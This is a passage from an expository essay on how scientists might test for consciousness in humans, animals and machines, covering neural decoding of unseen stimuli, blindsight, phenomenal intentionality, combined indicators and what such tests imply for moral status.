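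Even the four people who scored at chance may have seen a little. If someone's true accuracy were 53 per cent, a standard test with 500 trials would fail to distinguish that person from a guesser about six times in ten. A result from a larger group is less likely to depend on a few unusual people. Stein, Kaiser and colleagues (2021), in *The human visual system differentially represents subjectively and objectively invisible stimuli*, scanned 43 people as they viewed masked faces and houses. They found information about the category in both early and later visual areas, even when people could not tell faces from houses.

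Whether seen and unseen things produce similar states is less certain. In *No Evidence for Neural Overlap between Unconsciously Processed and Imagined Stimuli* (2021), classifiers could decode unseen stimuli in the left lateral occipital complex, but did not generalise between unseen stimuli and seen or imagined ones in any brain area. Accuracy within each condition was only 51 to 53 per cent in that region, which made any overlap hard to detect. But classifiers did generalise between seeing and imagining in several areas, so weak signals may not fully explain the result. *The role of awareness in shaping responses in human visual cortex* raises another problem, which is that neurons may respond to local features of a picture rather than to its category. An unseen cat and an unseen hammer differ in outline as well as in whether they are animate.

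Despite these uncertainties, decoding a feature clearly does not show that anyone experiences it. The colour constancy experiments support this, because the V4 cells Zeki recorded followed the colour of a paper while the monkeys were under anaesthetic. Passing both kinds of test may not be enough to show experience either. If the three people who scored above chance reported their experience accurately, information about the pictures influenced their choices without their experiencing the pictures. Blindsight, in which people act on things they report not seeing, is stronger evidence of this kind.

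Similarity tests may reveal more about experience if they compare the distances between brain states with how alike things look to people. Fleming and Shea (2024), in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, report that classifiers can read colour from both the primary visual cortex and V4, but only in V4 do the distances match the way colours look. For example, the state for red should be closer to the state for orange than to the state for green. They take this to suggest that V4 activity is part of the basis of colour experience. The results from anaesthetised monkeys suggest that it is not the whole basis. A useful experiment would check whether V4 keeps the same pattern of distances under anaesthetic.

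### Phenomenal intentionality

Shea thinks much mental representation is unconscious. People walking down a busy street keep adjusting their steps to the path and to other people without thinking about it, and Shea regards this as a process much like reasoning that operates on states about the world.

Other philosophers, including Terence Horgan, John Tienson and Uriah Kriegel, hold that aboutness comes originally from conscious experience. They call this phenomenal intentionality. One argument is that experience seems to settle what tracking leaves open. A person looking at a fly has no doubt whether they are thinking of a fly or of a small dark moving thing, even though both would have caused the same signals. Another argument involves an imagined brain, kept alive in a vat and stimulated so that its experiences match those of someone looking at fruit in an orchard. The brain has never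 had contact with fruit, but it would seem to itself to be looking at fruit.

Defenders of this view disagree about unconscious states. Galen Strawson denies that they are really about anything. John Searle thought that a state could be about something only if it could in principle become conscious. Kriegel thinks they have derived content, which depends on how an ideal interpreter would describe them. His account of unconscious states is therefore close to Dennett's account of all mental states.

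On any of these versions, a passed test shows original aboutness only if the system is conscious. An experimenter could not use the test to establish consciousness, because they would first have to know that the animal was conscious to say that its states are about the fruit in the full sense. On Shea's view, the experimenter can establish content first but learns little about experience by doing so.

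Experience may also do less to determine what a state is about than the argument about the fly requires. A person can tell a fly from a pellet by looking closely, remembering what flies are like, and using the word "fly", and a frog can do little or none of this. These abilities could explain, without any appeal to experience, why human thoughts have more definite content than frogs' states. Even if a frog has experiences, it is hard to see how they would settle whether the pellet looks like food to the frog.

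### Combining several indicators

Pennartz and colleagues treat aboutness as one sign of consciousness among others. They propose six indicators for animals:

- The animal acts towards goals and learns a model of its surroundings.
- Its brain has structures like those that support consciousness in people, or structures that do the same work.
- It can detect and distinguish stimuli, and can judge whether it perceived them.
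- It remembers what happened, where and when.
- It is subject to illusions, or sees an ambiguous picture in more than one way.
- It treats objects as staying in place while it moves around them.

One proposed indicator of intentionality is susceptibility to illusions, because an animal that sees motion in a still picture must be interpreting its input rather than copying it. Monkeys, like people, seem to see rotation in a static pattern. When researchers stroked a mouse's tail and a rubber tail in time with each other, then grasped the rubber one, the mouse reacted as if they had grasped its own. Susceptibility to illusions is by itself weak evidence of experience, because researchers can disrupt a language model's count of characters in much the same way, and fish, which have no cortex, are susceptible to an illusion of motion.

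The indicator that involves judging one's own perception addresses blindsight more directly. In 1995 Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig tested monkeys with damage to the primary visual cortex. The monkeys could locate a light in the affected part of their visual field when they had to choose a position. When they could instead press a key that meant "no light", they pressed it. Their choices of position show that they used information about the light, and their use of the key suggests that they did not experience it. Pennartz and colleagues warn that pressing the key might become a habit, and that an animal may press it just because doing so is well rewarded.

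They look for consistency among the indicators rather than treating any single one as decisive. They combine the scores into a graded result, somewhat as doctors add scores for eye opening, speech and movement in the Glasgow Coma Scale. Using this approach, they find reasonable evidence of consciousness in rodents and birds.

The combined score is stronger evidence if the indicators are independent. Suppose the initial probability that an animal is conscious is 10 per cent, and each indicator is twice as likely to appear in a conscious animal as in an unconscious one. If all six appear and are independent, they multiply the odds by 64, which raises the probability to about 88 per cent. If all six come from a single ability, such as building a model of the surroundings, they double the odds only once, which raises it to about 18 per cent. The real figure is probably in between, because the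 researchers derived all six from the idea that consciousness provides a survey of the animal's situation.

### Validating a test on new populations

These calculations assume we know how often conscious and unconscious animals pass each test. Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024), in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, describe this as the hardest problem for any test of consciousness, because nobody can independently check the results. They discuss three strategies for validating a test.

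A researcher may defend a new test by arguing that it is a version of one people already accept. Doctors treat a patient who squeezes a hand on request as conscious, so it is reasonable to treat a patient who imagines tennis on request the same way. This argument works only for the population for which people accept the original test. Bayne and colleagues say it would be implausible to treat command-following as reliable evidence of consciousness in an artificial system.

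A researcher may also derive a test from a theory of consciousness. But scientists take at least 22 theories seriously, and most of them describe adult human brains without specifying what would count as the same mechanism in an octopus or a computer. The reasoning can become circular too, because scientists need tests of consciousness to find out which theory is right.

Bayne and colleagues prefer to work outwards from people in small steps. They assume that consciousness is a natural kind, meaning that conscious systems share some underlying nature, as samples of gold do. Researchers would proceed as follows:

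1. Give several tests to healthy adults, who can report what they experience, and keep the tests that agree with the reports and with one another.
2. Give those tests to a neighbouring population, such as people under sedation or infants, along with new tests that suit that population.
3. Raise or lower confidence in each test according to how well it agrees with the others, and revise the conclusions about healthy adults if necessary.
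4. Use the revised tests on a population that is one step less like healthy adults.

They compare this to the history of thermometers. People first judged thermometers by whether their readings matched what felt hot or cold, and later trusted the readings enough to correct their own judgements.

Used alone, the two families of test would probably do badly at the first step. Healthy adults can have decodable states about pictures that they report not seeing, so a test based on decoding would produce many false positives. A test that also required people to use the information flexibly, for example to answer an unexpected question, might do better. Researchers would need to measure how often it succeeded with seen and unseen pictures before giving it to a monkey.

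At later steps, how similar a system is to adult humans depends on the measure. Newborn babies are closer to adults than octopuses are by ancestry, but perhaps not by problem-solving ability. Agreement between two tests may also mislead, because both may measure the same ability rather than consciousness. If consciousness has no common underlying nature, tests that work in people may not work anywhere else.

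### What follows for moral status

A being has moral status if its interests matter for their own sake. Bayne and colleagues note that many philosophers connect moral status with consciousness but disagree about why consciousness matters. The significance of a passed test depends on which of these philosophers is right.

On one view, any experience at all is enough. A positive result then matters only if it makes experience more likely, and unconscious perception shows that a state can have content without conscious experience. The result would matter more as part of a set of indicators that researchers had validated on similar animals.

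A more popular view requires experiences that feel good or bad. On this view, the tests on ripeness, shape and motion have the wrong target, because an animal could see a fruit clearly without feeling pleasure or pain. An experimenter would have to look for states that follow injury or reward and check how the animal weighs them against other things. In 2009 Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs were more likely to leave a shell of a kind they liked less, so the response was not a fixed reflex. Such a trade-off is better evidence of feeling than constancy is, though a system could make it without feeling anything.

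Some philosophers think that moral status depends on how complex a being's experiences are, or on whether it is conscious of itself. Showing that an animal has an internal state about a fruit is little evidence of complex experience or self-consciousness. A test for self-consciousness would need the animal itself, or one of its own mental states, as the target feature.

Behavioural tests have a more direct role in views that base moral status on agency. In the Kantian tradition, moral status depends on the ability to act for reasons, and Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in 2024 that sufficiently robust agency might give AI systems moral status even without consciousness. An animal that stops working for a food once the food has made it ill is acting on information about the outcome and its value, which is a first step towards such agency. Most people would require much more, such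 as the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them. Otherwise, a fruit fly that steers towards a remembered direction or a fairly simple robot might qualify.

People may have to decide how to treat a being long before researchers agree on a test for consciousness. Bayne and colleagues note that when the stakes are high, some people will accept weaker evidence and prefer a test that misses few conscious beings, even if it wrongly includes others. Suppose that ignoring a conscious animal's interests is ten times as bad as protecting an unconscious one. Protection is then the better choice whenever the probability of consciousness is above about 9 per cent. The animal with six overlapping indicators would qualify for protection, although it is much more likely to be unconscious than conscious.
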